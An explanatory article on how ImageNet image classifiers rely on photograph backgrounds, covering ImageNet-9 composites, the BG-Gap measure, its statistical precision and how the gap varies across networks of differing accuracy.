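# Background gaps in increasingly accurate ImageNet classifiers

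## ImageNet classifiers and why backgrounds predict labels

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and names the object in it. Most of the best-known classifiers were trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that has been the field's standard benchmark since 2010. The labelled object's pixels make up the foreground of a photograph, and everything else, such as grass, water or a kitchen table, makes up the background. Classifiers use both. When researchers put the same object on a different background or remove the background, accuracy falls, and the size of that drop is the background gap. More accurate classifiers usually have a smaller gap, but we can't tell from this alone whether the gap is approaching zero.

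### ImageNet and its accuracy figure

ImageNet takes its categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, counted 14,197,122 images under 21,841 headings. "ImageNet" usually means the much smaller part used in the yearly competition they describe, which has 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The organisers searched Flickr and other sites for the class names in several languages, then paid online workers to confirm that each photograph showed its class. When the organisers checked 1,500 test images by hand, they found 5 wrong labels. Each photograph has one label, whatever else is in it.

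Supervised training means learning from those labels. For each training photograph, the network outputs 1,000 probabilities, one per class. The training procedure then computes a loss, normally −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct class, and slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers (its weights) to reduce the loss. It goes through the whole training set dozens of times. The network's only guidance is the label, which doesn't include the object's location in the picture. ImageNet has rectangles drawn around the objects in about 40% of the training images, but ordinary classifiers never receive them.

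*Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) defines the two usual scores. Top-1 error is the proportion of images that the network classifies wrongly, and top-5 error is the proportion whose correct class is not among the network's five highest-ranked answers. The competition ranked its entrants by top-5 error, while work on backgrounds mostly uses top-1 accuracy, the proportion of images classified correctly. ImageNet accuracy, without further qualification, means top-1 accuracy on the 50,000 validation images, so one percentage point is 500 images. A network that falls from 58.19% to 50.73% has lost 7.46 percentage points, or 12.8% of its original accuracy.

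### From AlexNet to ConvNeXt

The winning top-5 error in the competition was 28.2% in 2010. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), it fell to 16.4% in 2012, 6.7% in 2014, 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, after which the organisers retired the classification track. A trained person has an error rate of about 5% on the same task. The large drop in 2012 came from AlexNet, a convolutional neural network. Such a network is a stack of layers, each of which slides small filters over the output of the layer before it. All the networks in the table below are convolutional. Their accuracies come from *Models and pre-trained weights*, the catalogue of trained networks for the PyTorch software library.

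| Network | What distinguishes it | Version | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | eight layers, trained on graphics processors | – | 56.5% |
| VGG (2014) | many layers of very small filters | VGG-16 | 71.6% |
| Inception (2014–15) | filters of several sizes side by side | Inception-v3 | 77.3% |
| ResNet (2015) | shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it, so that very deep networks can train | ResNet-50 | 76.1%, retrained 80.9% |
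| Wide-ResNet (2016) | a ResNet with more filters per layer | Wide-ResNet-50-2 | 78.5%, retrained 81.6% |
| MobileNet (2017–19) | small enough for phones | MobileNet-V3 Large | 74.0%, retrained 75.3% |
| EfficientNet (2019) | depth, width and image size grow together by a fixed rule | B0 and B7 | 77.7% and 84.1% |
| ConvNeXt (2022) | a ResNet revised with ideas from vision transformers, a rival family of networks | Tiny and Large | 82.5% and 84.4% |

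Size is a poor guide to accuracy in this list. EfficientNet-B0 is 21 points more accurate than AlexNet, though it has 5.3 million weights and AlexNet has 61.1 million. Accuracy also depends on training. The two figures for ResNet-50 are for the same design, which gained 4.7 points from a newer training method. A change in training might also alter the background gap, so comparing gaps across networks requires knowing which set of weights the experimenters used.

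Published accuracies also vary with the test procedure and the choice of images. In PyTorch's figures, AlexNet scores 56.5% when tested on one crop of each photograph, but it scores about 58% when its output is averaged over ten crops. *Time for a Background Check!* (Sehwag, Oak and colleagues, 2020) reports 74.3% for ResNet-18, a smaller ResNet that scores 69.8% in PyTorch's figures, but it uses only the 31,801 validation images in which the object fills between 5% and 70% of the frame. Differences of a point or two between papers therefore mean little.

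### Why a background predicts the label

In the average ImageNet class, the labelled object takes up 35.8% of the picture, and the rest is background. The background is related to the label because people photograph insects on leaves and flowers, and boats on water. The organisers gathered the photographs from the web, so the dataset reflects these habits.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a dark oval object is equally likely to be a beetle or a computer mouse judging by shape alone, and that a leaf appears behind the object nine times as often in photographs of beetles as in photographs of computer mice. When there is a leaf, Bayes' rule gives odds of 9 to 1 for the beetle. A network that ignores the leaf assigns 0.5 to each class, so its loss on these pictures is ln 2, or about 0.69. A network that uses the leaf assigns 0.9 to the beetle, which lowers its average loss to −0.9 ln 0.9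 − 0.1 ln 0.1, or about 0.33, and raises its accuracy from 50% to 90%. Training can use any feature that lowers the loss, so it moves the network towards using the leaf.

Validation does not discourage a network from relying on backgrounds, because the organisers collected the validation and test photographs with the same searches as the training photographs. Beetles, for example, sit on leaves in all three sets. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) note in *Noise or Signal* that any correlation between image and label that carries over from the training set to the test set can raise measured accuracy. Sehwag and colleagues add that the usual loss has no term that rewards a network for giving the same answer when the background changes. A network could still learn to ignore backgrounds if the object alone were always enough to identify the class. It often is not, because ImageNet has 1,000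 classes, including 120 dog breeds, and many of its photographs are blurred or cluttered.

Xiao and colleagues give an example in which a ResNet-50 correctly classifies a photograph of an insect. The network also predicts "insect" from the background alone, with the insect removed, but it misclassifies the insect when it appears on plain black or on a background from another class. This is a single picture, chosen to illustrate the point, and the network also classifies two altered versions correctly. Still, it shows that the background can be enough for a correct prediction even when the object alone is not.

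In 2011 the competition's organisers added a task that required entrants to name an object and draw a box around it. Russakovsky and colleagues explain that its purpose was to test whether algorithms learn the appearance of the object "rather than its image context". AlexNet's team won both tasks in 2012, with a top-5 error of 16.4% for naming and 34.2% for naming and locating. The difference between these errors doesn't measure reliance on backgrounds, because a network can recognise an object and still draw a bad box.

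Relying on backgrounds matters mainly because objects sometimes appear in unusual places. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) illustrates this with cows that recognition software finds and names correctly on Alpine pastures but misses or misnames on a beach. The paper's test used images from twenty camera traps, automatic cameras that biologists use to monitor wild animals. Software trained on pictures from a handful of locations did poorly at new ones, and classifiers did especially poorly. Lighting changes between locations along with the background, so the result does not isolate the background's share of the loss. The test does reflect how biologists want to use such software, which is to train it on a few sites and put cameras at many more. It remains in use, and *WildIng* (2026) combines the same images with photographs from the Serengeti to study how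 well wildlife classifiers trained in one region work in another.

Using the background can be reasonable. Xiao and colleagues point out that people also rely on context, which may be indispensable when the object is blurred or distorted. For example, a classifier that labels a smudge on a flower as an insect is making a sensible guess. Relying on the background becomes a problem when it leads the classifier to mislabel an object that is clearly visible.

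### An AlexNet with the object blacked out

Zhu, Xie and Yuille (2016) made an early and detailed measurement of how well backgrounds predict ImageNet labels, before MobileNet, EfficientNet and ConvNeXt existed. In *Object Recognition with and without Objects*, they used the rectangles that annotators had drawn around the labelled objects to make two sets of images, one with the rectangles blacked out and the other with each photograph cropped to its rectangle. They trained a separate AlexNet on each kind of image and tested every network on every kind. For the background training set, they dropped photographs in which the object covered more than half the frame, which left 289,031. They kept all 50,000 validation images for the test, including those that turned almost entirely black.

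| AlexNet trained on | Whole images | Objects only | Backgrounds only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole images | 58.19% | 50.73% | 3.83% |
| Objects only | 33.42% | 60.82% | 1.44% |
| Backgrounds only | 4.26% | 1.69% | 14.41% |

An ordinary AlexNet, which had never trained on a blacked-out image, was right 3.83% of the time with the object hidden, about 38 times the 0.1% expected from random guessing among 1,000 classes. An AlexNet trained only on backgrounds reached 14.41%, and the right class was among its top five answers for 29.62% of the images. The 14.41% indicates how much information about the label an AlexNet can extract from the surroundings when it has nothing else to learn from, and the 3.83% indicates how much of that information an ordinarily trained network can still use without the object.

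Xiao and colleagues pointed out four years later that the black rectangles are themselves a large change to the picture, which weakens both figures. An ordinary AlexNet has not been trained on such rectangles, so they may lower its score, and the 3.83% may underestimate what the background contributes. A network trained on them can learn the hidden object's size and proportions from the rectangle's outline, so the 14.41% may be too high an estimate.

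Zhu and colleagues also estimated how much the background helps when the object is visible. They fed the cropped object to the object network and the image with the object blacked out to the background network, then took a weighted sum of the outputs. Accuracy rose from 60.82% for the object network alone to 61.75%, a small gain that depends on someone having marked the object beforehand. When the networks instead used boxes from an automatic program, accuracy was far lower, and the background network added 1.12 points, from 40.71% to 41.83%.

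People were much worse than the network at classifying images from the background alone. Zhu and colleagues merged the 1,000 classes into 127 broader ones to make the task manageable, then showed volunteers 256 images, at around two minutes per image. Given only the background, the volunteers were right 18.36% of the time, while an AlexNet trained on backgrounds was right 41.65% of the time. Given only the object, the volunteers scored 81.25% and an AlexNet trained on objects scored 75.32%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the volunteers, who knew the 127 classes but had far less practice than the network, which trained on hundreds of thousands of images. But it suggests that backgrounds contain regularities that people do not ordinarily notice or need.

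Zhu and colleagues tested only one network design, and later networks have exceeded its accuracy by more than 25 points. They also never placed objects on different backgrounds, so they could not measure how often a misleading background makes a network misclassify a visible object. Later researchers tested more designs and changed the backgrounds. The most influential work used ImageNet-9, a 2020 test set in which Xiao and colleagues pasted objects onto new backgrounds.

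### Three possible answers

Comparing many networks can show how the background gap changes as ImageNet accuracy rises. There are three possibilities. The gap may keep closing, shrinking toward zero with each gain in accuracy. It may level off, no longer shrinking even as accuracy continues to rise. Or it may only track accuracy, meaning that a network's overall accuracy is enough to predict its gap, and better networks lose less on strange backgrounds simply because they make fewer mistakes of every kind.

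## How a background gap is defined and measured

Choosing among these possibilities requires a gap defined the same way for every network. But researchers have used "the gap" for several different subtractions, and for a single network, one can give a gap three times as large as another. Many of the measurements use ImageNet-9, which Xiao and colleagues released in 2020 and presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2021.

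### Building ImageNet-9

Cutting an object out of a photograph requires knowing roughly where it is, so Xiao and colleagues used only images with an annotated rectangle, or bounding box, around the object. Too few images have one to support a test on all 1,000 classes, so the team merged classes that share an ancestor in WordNet into nine broad ones: dog (116 ImageNet classes), bird (52), vehicle (42), reptile (36), carnivore (35), insect (27), musical instrument (26), primate (20) and fish (16). The carnivore class excludes dogs, although WordNet counts them as carnivores. The nine classes cover 370 of ImageNet's classes. The test leaves out the other 630, which include foods, furniture and landscapes.

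Xiao and colleagues randomly removed images from the larger broad classes so that each class has 5,045 training images and 450 test images, for a total of 4,050 test images. They included only photographs that had exactly one bounding box, with more than half of that box still in view after the crop that classifiers normally take.

Xiao and colleagues used GrabCut, a standard segmentation program, to find the object's outline inside its box. GrabCut initially treats everything outside the box as background and models the colours inside and outside. It then reassigns each pixel to whichever model fits it better, preferring boundaries along visible edges, and repeats until the outline settles. Xiao and colleagues discarded the photographs on which it failed. They also checked the test set by hand, removing cut-outs that had kept a lot of the old background or missed the object, and "background"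 images that still showed the class, such as a photograph of two dogs in which only one had a box. They did not check the training images this way, so those are messier.

Each photograph then appears in eight versions.

| Version | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Original | unchanged | unchanged |
| Only-BG-B | bounding box filled with black | unchanged |
| Only-BG-T | bounding box covered with tiled background | unchanged |
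| No-FG | object's outline filled with black | unchanged |
| Only-FG | unchanged | black |
| Mixed-Same | unchanged | from a random image of the same class |
| Mixed-Rand | unchanged | from a random image of a random class |
| Mixed-Next | unchanged | from a random image of the next class in a fixed order |

Only-BG-T takes the largest horizontal or vertical strip that lies wholly outside the object's bounding box, repeats it across the whole image, and uses the result to cover the object. Xiao and colleagues chose this simple method over a neural network that fills holes realistically, because such a network might have learned to fill a hole on a flower with an insect. The three Mixed versions take their backgrounds from Only-BG-T, so each composite places the object from one photograph over another photograph whose own object is covered by tiles.

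### Turning 1,000 possible answers into nine

A network trained on ImageNet predicts one of 1,000 classes, but ImageNet-9 has nine, so the predictions must be converted. The paper by Xiao and colleagues does not specify how, and the choice of method affects the result.

The simplest rule is to map the network's top answer to its broad class. "Beagle" counts as "dog", and any of the 630 classes outside the nine broad classes counts as wrong. The alternative is to add up the probabilities within each broad class and choose the class with the largest total. *DECAF* (You, 2026), a method for interpreting how a classifier responds when an image changes, uses summed probabilities to convert the outputs of ImageNet classifiers to the nine classes.

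Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network classifies an image of a dog pasted onto a lake. It gives 0.20 to "lakeside", which is an ImageNet class, and 0.06 to each of ten dog breeds. The lookup rule marks it wrong because its top answer is "lakeside", while summing gives dog 0.60 and marks it right. Now suppose the image shows a beetle on a lawn of the kind that often appears behind dogs, and the network gives 0.30 to the beetle and 0.004 to each of the 116 dog classes. The lookup rule marks it right, but summing gives dog 0.46 and marks it wrong, because the lawn's small effect on each dog class adds up over all 116.

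Summing could therefore narrow the gap between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand by correctly classifying objects that a strange background had pushed into one of the 630 outside classes. It could also widen the gap, because the probability that a typical dog background gives to the dog classes grows a great deal when summed. Which effect is larger has to be measured, and it may differ between networks, since some spread their probabilities more thinly across classes than others. Because the choice of rule can change the gap, gaps computed under the two rules should not be reported in the same table.

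The lookup rule also changes the accuracy expected from random guessing. A classifier that picks one of nine classes at random is right 11.1% of the time. If a 1,000-class network picked its top answer at random and the lookup rule applied, it would be right for 11.6% of dogs but only 1.6% of fish, and its average over the nine equally common classes would be 4.1%. The rule matters most for images without an object. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scores 17.8% on Only-BG-T, while a ResNet-50 that Xiao and colleagues trained to choose among the nine classes scores 43.6%. They interpret the difference as a sign that the ImageNet-trained network relies less on backgrounds. That may be right, but if they used the lookup rule, part of the difference would arise because the ImageNet network can give answers outside the nine classes, such as "lakeside", and the other network can't.

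### Three losses that go by one name

Researchers commonly use three differences in accuracy to measure background gaps. The total drop is accuracy on Original minus accuracy on Mixed-Rand, and it measures the full effect of moving an object to an arbitrary new background. Accuracy on Original minus accuracy on Only-FG measures the effect of replacing the background with black. The BG-Gap, which Xiao and colleagues introduced, is accuracy on Mixed-Same minus accuracy on Mixed-Rand. Both versions replace the background, but Mixed-Same uses one from the object's class, while Mixed-Rand uses one from a random class.

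The table shows these measures for two ResNet-50 models. One was trained on all of ImageNet and has an ImageNet accuracy of 77.6%. The other was trained on IN-9L, a larger training set of the ImageNet images in the nine classes, with or without bounding boxes.

| | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on IN-9L |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Mixed-Same | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Mixed-Rand | 76.3% | 75.6% |
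| Only-FG | – | 84.1% |
| Total drop | 19.9 points | 20.7 points |
| Part lost on a same-class background | 13.9 points | 6.4 points |
| BG-Gap | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Original minus Only-FG | – | 12.2 points |

The ImageNet-trained network loses 19.9 points of accuracy in all. It loses 13.9 of these when the object is moved onto a background from another photograph, even though that background still fits the object's class. Only the remaining 6.0 points depend on the background's class, so using the full 19.9 to measure the network's reliance on background class would overstate it by about a factor of three.

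The two networks have nearly the same total drop, but their BG-Gaps differ by 8.3 points. The choice of training set therefore appears to matter a great deal for the BG-Gap but hardly at all for the total drop. Xiao and colleagues tested whether ImageNet's larger number of classes or images explains the smaller BG-Gap, and neither accounts for much of it.

For the network trained on IN-9L, a random background lowers accuracy by 20.7 points and a black one by 12.2. A wrong background therefore reduces this network's accuracy more than no background does. But black backgrounds are unusual in photographs, so the 12.2-point drop includes the effect of an odd-looking image as well as the loss of useful context. When Xiao and colleagues blurred the background, standard networks did better than on black backgrounds but worse than on Mixed-Same, which makes sense because blurring preserves colors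 such as the green of a meadow.

The BG-Gap should be zero for a network trained on images whose backgrounds have no connection with the label. A ResNet-50 trained on such images, called Mixed-Rand, scored 71.3% on Mixed-Same and 71.5% on Mixed-Rand, a BG-Gap of −0.2 points. A ResNet-50 trained on the same number of unaltered images had a BG-Gap of 20.2 points. The Mixed-Rand network's total drop was also small, at 1.7 points, but this is harder to interpret because the network had trained on composites and had become used to pasted objects as well as random backgrounds.

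### What Mixed-Same controls for

Pasting changes a picture in ways unrelated to the object's setting. The edges are rough, and the light on the object doesn't match the light around it. GrabCut may have trimmed a leg or an antenna, and the cut-out can carry a fringe of its old background. Xiao and colleagues included Mixed-Same because its images have the same rough edges and leftover fringes as those in Mixed-Rand, so subtracting one accuracy from the other should cancel the effects the two versions share.

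The cancellation is exact only if pasting does the same damage on both kinds of background, which is doubtful. A fish pasted onto another fish's blue water has a seam that is hard to see, while the same fish on a forest floor has a sharp, bright outline. If visible seams confuse networks, some of the BG-Gap is a pasting artefact. Leftover fringes probably have the opposite effect. A rim of water around the fish is redundant on water, but on a forest floor it may be the only remaining context that fits the fish, so it could raise Mixed-Rand accuracy and make the BG-Gap too small. The accuracies alone are not enough to determine the net effect.

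Mixed-Same also matches classes only at the level of the nine groups. A duck on an eagle's rocky ledge counts as having a same-class background because both are birds. The network may well lose accuracy there because the background is wrong for a duck, and the 13.9 points would include this loss as well as the damage from rough edges. The 13.9 points are therefore not an estimate of pasting artefacts alone, and the 6.0 points probably underestimate how much the background's content matters.

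The random draw in Mixed-Rand shrinks the BG-Gap a little further. Xiao and colleagues describe its backgrounds as carrying no information about the label, which requires drawing the background's class evenly from all nine, including the object's own. About one image in nine therefore has a matching background by chance. If the ResNet-50 scores 82.3% on those images, as it does on Mixed-Same, its accuracy *w* on the rest follows from 76.3 = 82.3/9 + 8*w*/9, which gives about 75.5%. The loss from a background of a different class is then nearly 6.8 points, or nine eighths of the BG-Gap. This factor is the same for every network, so the correction does not affect comparisons between them.

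Mixed-Next backgrounds always come from another class, so they never match the object's class by chance. The ResNet-50 trained on IN-9L scores 71.2% on Mixed-Next, 18.7 points below its score on Mixed-Same. The nine-eighths correction would predict a difference of 16.1 points. The other 2.6 points may reflect the class pairs that the fixed order produces, since some backgrounds are more misleading for a given object than others.

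### How object size gives the class away

Xiao and colleagues' background-only images can reveal the size of the hidden object, as the black rectangles in Zhu and colleagues' AlexNet experiment could. In Only-BG-B the rectangle is visible, and in Only-BG-T the repeated tiles can show where the box was. An object's size in the image is related to its class, because photographers fill the frame with some things and stand back from others.

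To estimate how much information about the object leaks into the background-only images, Xiao and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 on them that had been trained on Only-FG images, which show objects on black. This network could not have learned which backgrounds go with which classes, but it still scored about 23%, compared with 11.1% for guessing among nine classes. A network trained on Mixed-Rand, where the backgrounds are uninformative, scored about 15%. Xiao and colleagues suggest that this network may have learned less about object size because size is harder to measure in composite images.

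A background-only accuracy of 20% is weak evidence that a network can infer anything from the background, since most or all of it could come from the shape of the hole where the object was. The IN-9L network's 43.6% is well above what the Only-FG network got from the hole's size alone, so a considerable part of it must come from the background itself. No-FG images leak even more information about the object, because they black it out along its outline and leave a silhouette, and the Only-FG network scores 27.9% on them.

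Object size affects the BG-Gap much less, because the object appears at the same size in Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand and so gives the same size information about the class in both. Size may still have a small effect, because the tiled patch in the new background shows the size of the object that used to be there. That size tends to fit the class in Mixed-Same but usually doesn't in Mixed-Rand.

### Designs with different controls

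Other test sets paste objects in ways that allow only some of these subtractions. *ImageNet-BG* (2025) contains 434,121 images, including unaltered ones, sorted by quality, background type, particular background, and class, in that order. One folder, for example, holds very good composites on a photograph of a real beach. Researchers can test many classes on the same beach, which ImageNet-9 doesn't allow, and can easily compare settings. The collection has no version that gives each object a new background typical of its own class, so researchers can compute the total drop, which includes the damage from pasting, but not a BG-Gap. They can use the five quality levels, from bad to very good, to leave out the worst composites. This filtering should reduce the damage, but it doesn't measure how much remains.

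Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, directly measured how much the editing itself changes accuracy. The study cuts animals and vehicles from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with hand-drawn outlines, and pastes them onto eight kinds of background, such as grass, sea and buildings. Li also made a check image for each object by pasting it back onto its own photograph. The check image differs from the original only in the blended edges and one extra crop and resize of the surroundings, so any change in accuracy between the two must come from the editing. Li excluded classifiers whose number of correct answers on 800 check images differed from their number on the 800 originals by more than eight, or one percentage point. Even with hand-drawn outlines, this rule excluded 2 of the 20 classifiers reserved for the final measurements on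 one set of photographs and 6 on another.

The check measures only the net change in accuracy, so a classifier passes if pasting corrects 30 answers and spoils 30 others. It also tests the seam on the object's own background, where it is least visible. Li therefore altered the seams by blurring the outline and by trimming it by one pixel. The accuracy loss under study, which compared one way of matching objects to backgrounds with others, changed by less than half a point. This suggests that seams have little effect on differences between composites, such as the BG-Gap, but it doesn't show how much they affect the total drop, which compares an image that has a seam with one that doesn't.

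Li's design also scales every object so that the longer side of its bounding box spans 134 pixels of a 224-pixel image. A classifier therefore can't use size to identify the class, although it can still use proportions. Each object also appears alone on flat grey, which serves the same purpose as Only-FG in ImageNet-9.

ImageNet-9 has no check images to separate the effect of cutting and pasting from the effect of moving to a different background of the same class. The two effects therefore can't be separated in the ResNet-50's 13.9-point drop or in its total drop.

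### How precise a gap is

A BG-Gap of 6.0 points comes from one sample of 4,050 objects, and another sample would give a slightly different figure. Because each object appears in both Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand, the uncertainty depends on how many objects change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Let *b* be the share of objects that the network gets right on Mixed-Same and wrong on Mixed-Rand, and let *c* be the share for which the reverse is true. The gap is *b* − *c*, and its standard error, the typical size of the chance deviation, is

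√[(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²) / 4,050].

Published accuracies determine *b* − *c* but only set bounds on *b* + *c*. For the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, *b* + *c* must lie between 0.06, if the random background never helps, and about 0.41, so the standard error is between 0.4 and 1.0 points. If the network's success on an object in Mixed-Same were unrelated to its success on the same object in Mixed-Rand, the standard error would be 0.9 points. It is probably lower, because both images contain the same object. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so the BG-Gap of 6.0 is clearly above zero but could easily be 5 or 7.

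The difference between two networks' gaps carries the uncertainty of both. With standard errors of 0.6 to 0.9 points each, and treating the errors as independent, two gaps must differ by roughly 2 points before the difference is unlikely to be chance. Two of the ImageNet-trained networks that Xiao and colleagues compared have gaps of 8.7 and 7.8 points, which are too close to rank. The 8.3-point difference between the two ResNet-50s is well above the threshold. Because all networks are tested on the same images, they tend to get the same ones wrong, which can make a comparison somewhat more precise than this estimate, by an amount that could be calculated from their individual answers.

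Composites that share a background are not independent, so Li estimated uncertainty by redrawing the source photographs 2,000 times instead of treating every composite as a separate observation. This estimate leaves out some sources of variation, such as the random start used in training, which would shift a design's gap by an amount that a test set can't measure. A gap for one broad class is based on only 450 images, so its standard error is about three times that of the overall gap, and a five-point difference between, say, birds and reptiles could be due to chance.

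## Larger gaps in weaker models and more use of backgrounds in stronger ones

In 2020, two groups compared ImageNet classifiers of differing accuracy on altered backgrounds. Both found that the more accurate networks lost less accuracy when the background changed, but were also better at naming an object from its background alone. Xiao and colleagues write in their abstract that more accurate models "tend to depend on backgrounds less", and later that better models are capable of exploiting background correlations. These statements are compatible because they describe different abilities.

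### Use and dependence

A network uses the background if it can predict the object's class when the object is missing. Background-only accuracy measures this. A network depends on the background if it classifies the original photograph correctly but misclassifies the same object after the background changes. The BG-Gap and the total drop both measure dependence.

A network can use backgrounds without depending on them. It may have learned that images of reefs usually contain fish and still recognise a fish on a lawn. It can also depend on a background that wouldn't help it identify the object by itself, for example if it recognises a blurred speck as a bird only when there is sky around it.

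### Five networks trained on ImageNet

Xiao and colleagues tested five pretrained ImageNet networks on ImageNet-9. Four of the designs were listed earlier. The fifth, DPN-92, is a "dual path" network, which combines ResNet's shortcuts with a second path that reuses the outputs of earlier layers. The paper's plot labels the MobileNet-v3 as "MobileNet-v3s", so it is probably the small version, which is weaker than the MobileNet-V3 Large listed earlier.

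| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | BG-Gap | Total drop | Background-only (Only-BG-T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-v3 | 67.9% | 69.7% | 56.1% | 13.6 points | 34.9 points | 15.7% |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 77.2% | 79.7% | 67.8% | 11.9 points | 27.8 points | 11.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 77.6% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 points | 19.9 points | 17.8% |
| Wide-ResNet-50x2 | 78.5% | 81.7% | 73.0% | 8.7 points | 22.8 points | 20.7% |
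| DPN-92 | 80.0% | 85.4% | 77.6% | 7.8 points | 19.2 points | 20.6% |

The weakest network has the largest BG-Gap and the largest total drop, and the strongest network has a BG-Gap a little over half as large. The gap does not shrink steadily with accuracy, since ResNet-50 has the smallest BG-Gap although two other networks are more accurate. Its gap is 1.8 points smaller than DPN-92's, which could be chance because two gaps must differ by roughly 2 points to be distinguishable. Chance is unlikely to explain the 5.9-point difference between the BG-Gaps of EfficientNet-b0 and ResNet-50, whose ImageNet accuracies differ by only 0.4 points, so something besides accuracy affects the gap.

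The total drop is 15.7 points smaller for DPN-92 than for MobileNet-v3. A smaller BG-Gap accounts for 5.8 of those points. The other 9.9 come from a smaller loss when an object is moved to another background of its own class, where MobileNet-v3 loses 21.3 points and DPN-92 loses 11.4. Nearly two thirds of the improvement therefore has little to do with misleading backgrounds. It may reflect better handling of pasted images, or of backgrounds that fit only the broad class.

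### The fitted lines

Xiao and colleagues also plotted accuracy on five altered test sets against ImageNet accuracy and fitted a straight line to each set. All five lines rise, including those for images without the object, but the lines for the three Mixed sets rise faster than the line for Only-BG-T. Among the Mixed sets, accuracy grows fastest where the background is most misleading, so the gaps between Mixed-Same, Mixed-Rand and Mixed-Next shrink as ImageNet accuracy rises. Xiao and colleagues are describing this convergence when they write that the gap "trends towards closing".

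The evidence that the BG-Gap narrows as accuracy rises is weak. In linear fits to the five networks in the table, each extra point of ImageNet accuracy goes with an extra 1.23 points on Mixed-Same, 1.72 on Mixed-Rand and 0.32 on Only-BG-T. The BG-Gap therefore narrows by 0.49 points per point of accuracy, but with a standard error of 0.24 and only five networks, the fit can't rule out a flat line. Most of the information comes from MobileNet-v3, because the other four networks lie within 2.8 points of one another. Without it, the estimated slope is −0.7 with a standard error of 1.3, so the gap could be narrowing quickly or widening.

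A straight line also can't show a gap levelling off. The fitted line would reach a gap of zero at about 96% ImageNet accuracy if extended beyond the data, but any falling straight line reaches zero somewhere. The most accurate network in the table scores 80.0%, which was strong for an ordinary pretrained network in 2020 but is below what current networks reach. The trend is best read as a comparison between one weak network and four stronger ones at that date.

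### Five networks trained on nine classes

The second set of networks in the same study is more uniform, because Xiao and colleagues trained all five themselves with the same settings on the nine broad classes of IN-9L. Each network made 200 passes through the training set, with the same step sizes and the same random cropping, flipping and colour changes. Differences between these networks therefore come from their design or from chance, not from a better training method. The networks can't classify images into the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so accuracy on Original replaces ImageNet accuracy. ShuffleNet is a small network meant for phones, and VGG16-BN is VGG-16 with an added step that rescales the output of each layer.

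| Network | Original | BG-Gap | Total drop | Background-only (Only-BG-T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 86.7% | 22.0 points | 32.5 points | 41.5% |
| ShuffleNet | 95.7% | 17.3 points | 26.3 points | 43.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 96.3% | 14.3 points | 20.7 points | 43.6% |
| Wide-ResNet-50x2 | 97.2% | 12.6 points | 19.2 points | 45.1% |
| VGG16-BN | 97.6% | 13.0 points | 19.6 points | 45.7% |

Here the BG-Gap falls at every step but the last, where it rises by 0.4 points, well within chance. This series is better evidence than the ImageNet-trained one that stronger designs depend less on the background's class, but the dependence falls slowly. From AlexNet to VGG16-BN, the error rate on untouched photographs drops by more than four fifths, from 13.3% to 2.4%, while the BG-Gap drops by only about two fifths.

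All five gaps are large for reasons related to training on nine classes. ResNet-50 and Wide-ResNet-50x2 appear in both series. Wide-ResNet-50x2 has the smaller gap after training on nine classes (12.6 points against 14.3) but the larger gap after training on ImageNet (8.7 against 6.0). The nine-class difference could be chance, but the ImageNet difference probably isn't. So two designs may rank differently with different weights.

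### Right answers without the object

Background-only accuracy rises slightly in both tables. Among the networks trained on ImageNet, it rises from 15.7% for MobileNet-v3 to 20.6% for DPN-92, with a dip to 11.9% for EfficientNet-b0. These scores lie between the 11.1% expected from guessing and the roughly 23% achievable from object size alone, so they are weak evidence that the networks use the scene. The nine-class networks score well above that range, at 41.5% to 45.7%.

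Xiao and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 solely on Only-BG-T images, and it scored 50.3% on the Only-BG-T test set. A ResNet-50 trained on the same number of ordinary photographs scored 40.5%. An ordinary network thus learns most of the background information that a specialised one can, even though it can also learn from the objects. This leaves stronger designs limited room to improve on this test, at least with nine classes and this amount of data.

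Xiao and colleagues offer two explanations for the rise. Networks may need backgrounds to reach their reported accuracies. Alternatively, the training method or the type of network may favour background features even where they aren't necessary, in which case a different training method could remove them. Their experiment with random backgrounds gives some support to the first explanation. The ResNet-50 trained on Mixed-Rand images, which had largely learned to ignore backgrounds, scored 73.2% on Original, against 86.0% for a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs. Part of this 12.7-point gap must come from training on composites and testing on real photographs, so it overstates the value of backgrounds. Still, it fits poorly with their suggestion that ignoring backgrounds may not reduce accuracy. They base that suggestion on the trend across networks, but the more accurate networks in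 that trend get more right answers from backgrounds instead of ignoring them.

Sehwag and colleagues tested background use on a larger scale, with 32 pretrained networks and all 1,000 classes. They covered the object with a white patch, which they expected to disturb the networks less than random noise would. They left out photographs of very small objects, because most networks still answered correctly when the object was masked and most failed when shown the object alone. The AlexNet that Zhu and colleagues trained on backgrounds also did better where the object was small. Leaving out photographs of very small objects therefore probably lowers measured background use. Sehwag and colleagues also left out very large objects, which leave little background to switch.

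| Network | Unaltered images | Object whitened out |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 74.3% | 0.89% |
| MobileNet-v3 | 76.5% | 0.93% |
| ResNet-101 | 80.7% | 1.55% |
| Wide-ResNet-50-2 | 81.7% | 2.28% |
| EfficientNet-b1 | 83.6% | 3.78% |
| ResNeXt50-32x4d, extra data | 84.6% | 3.75% |
| ResNeXt101-32x48d, extra data | 87.4% | 5.88% |

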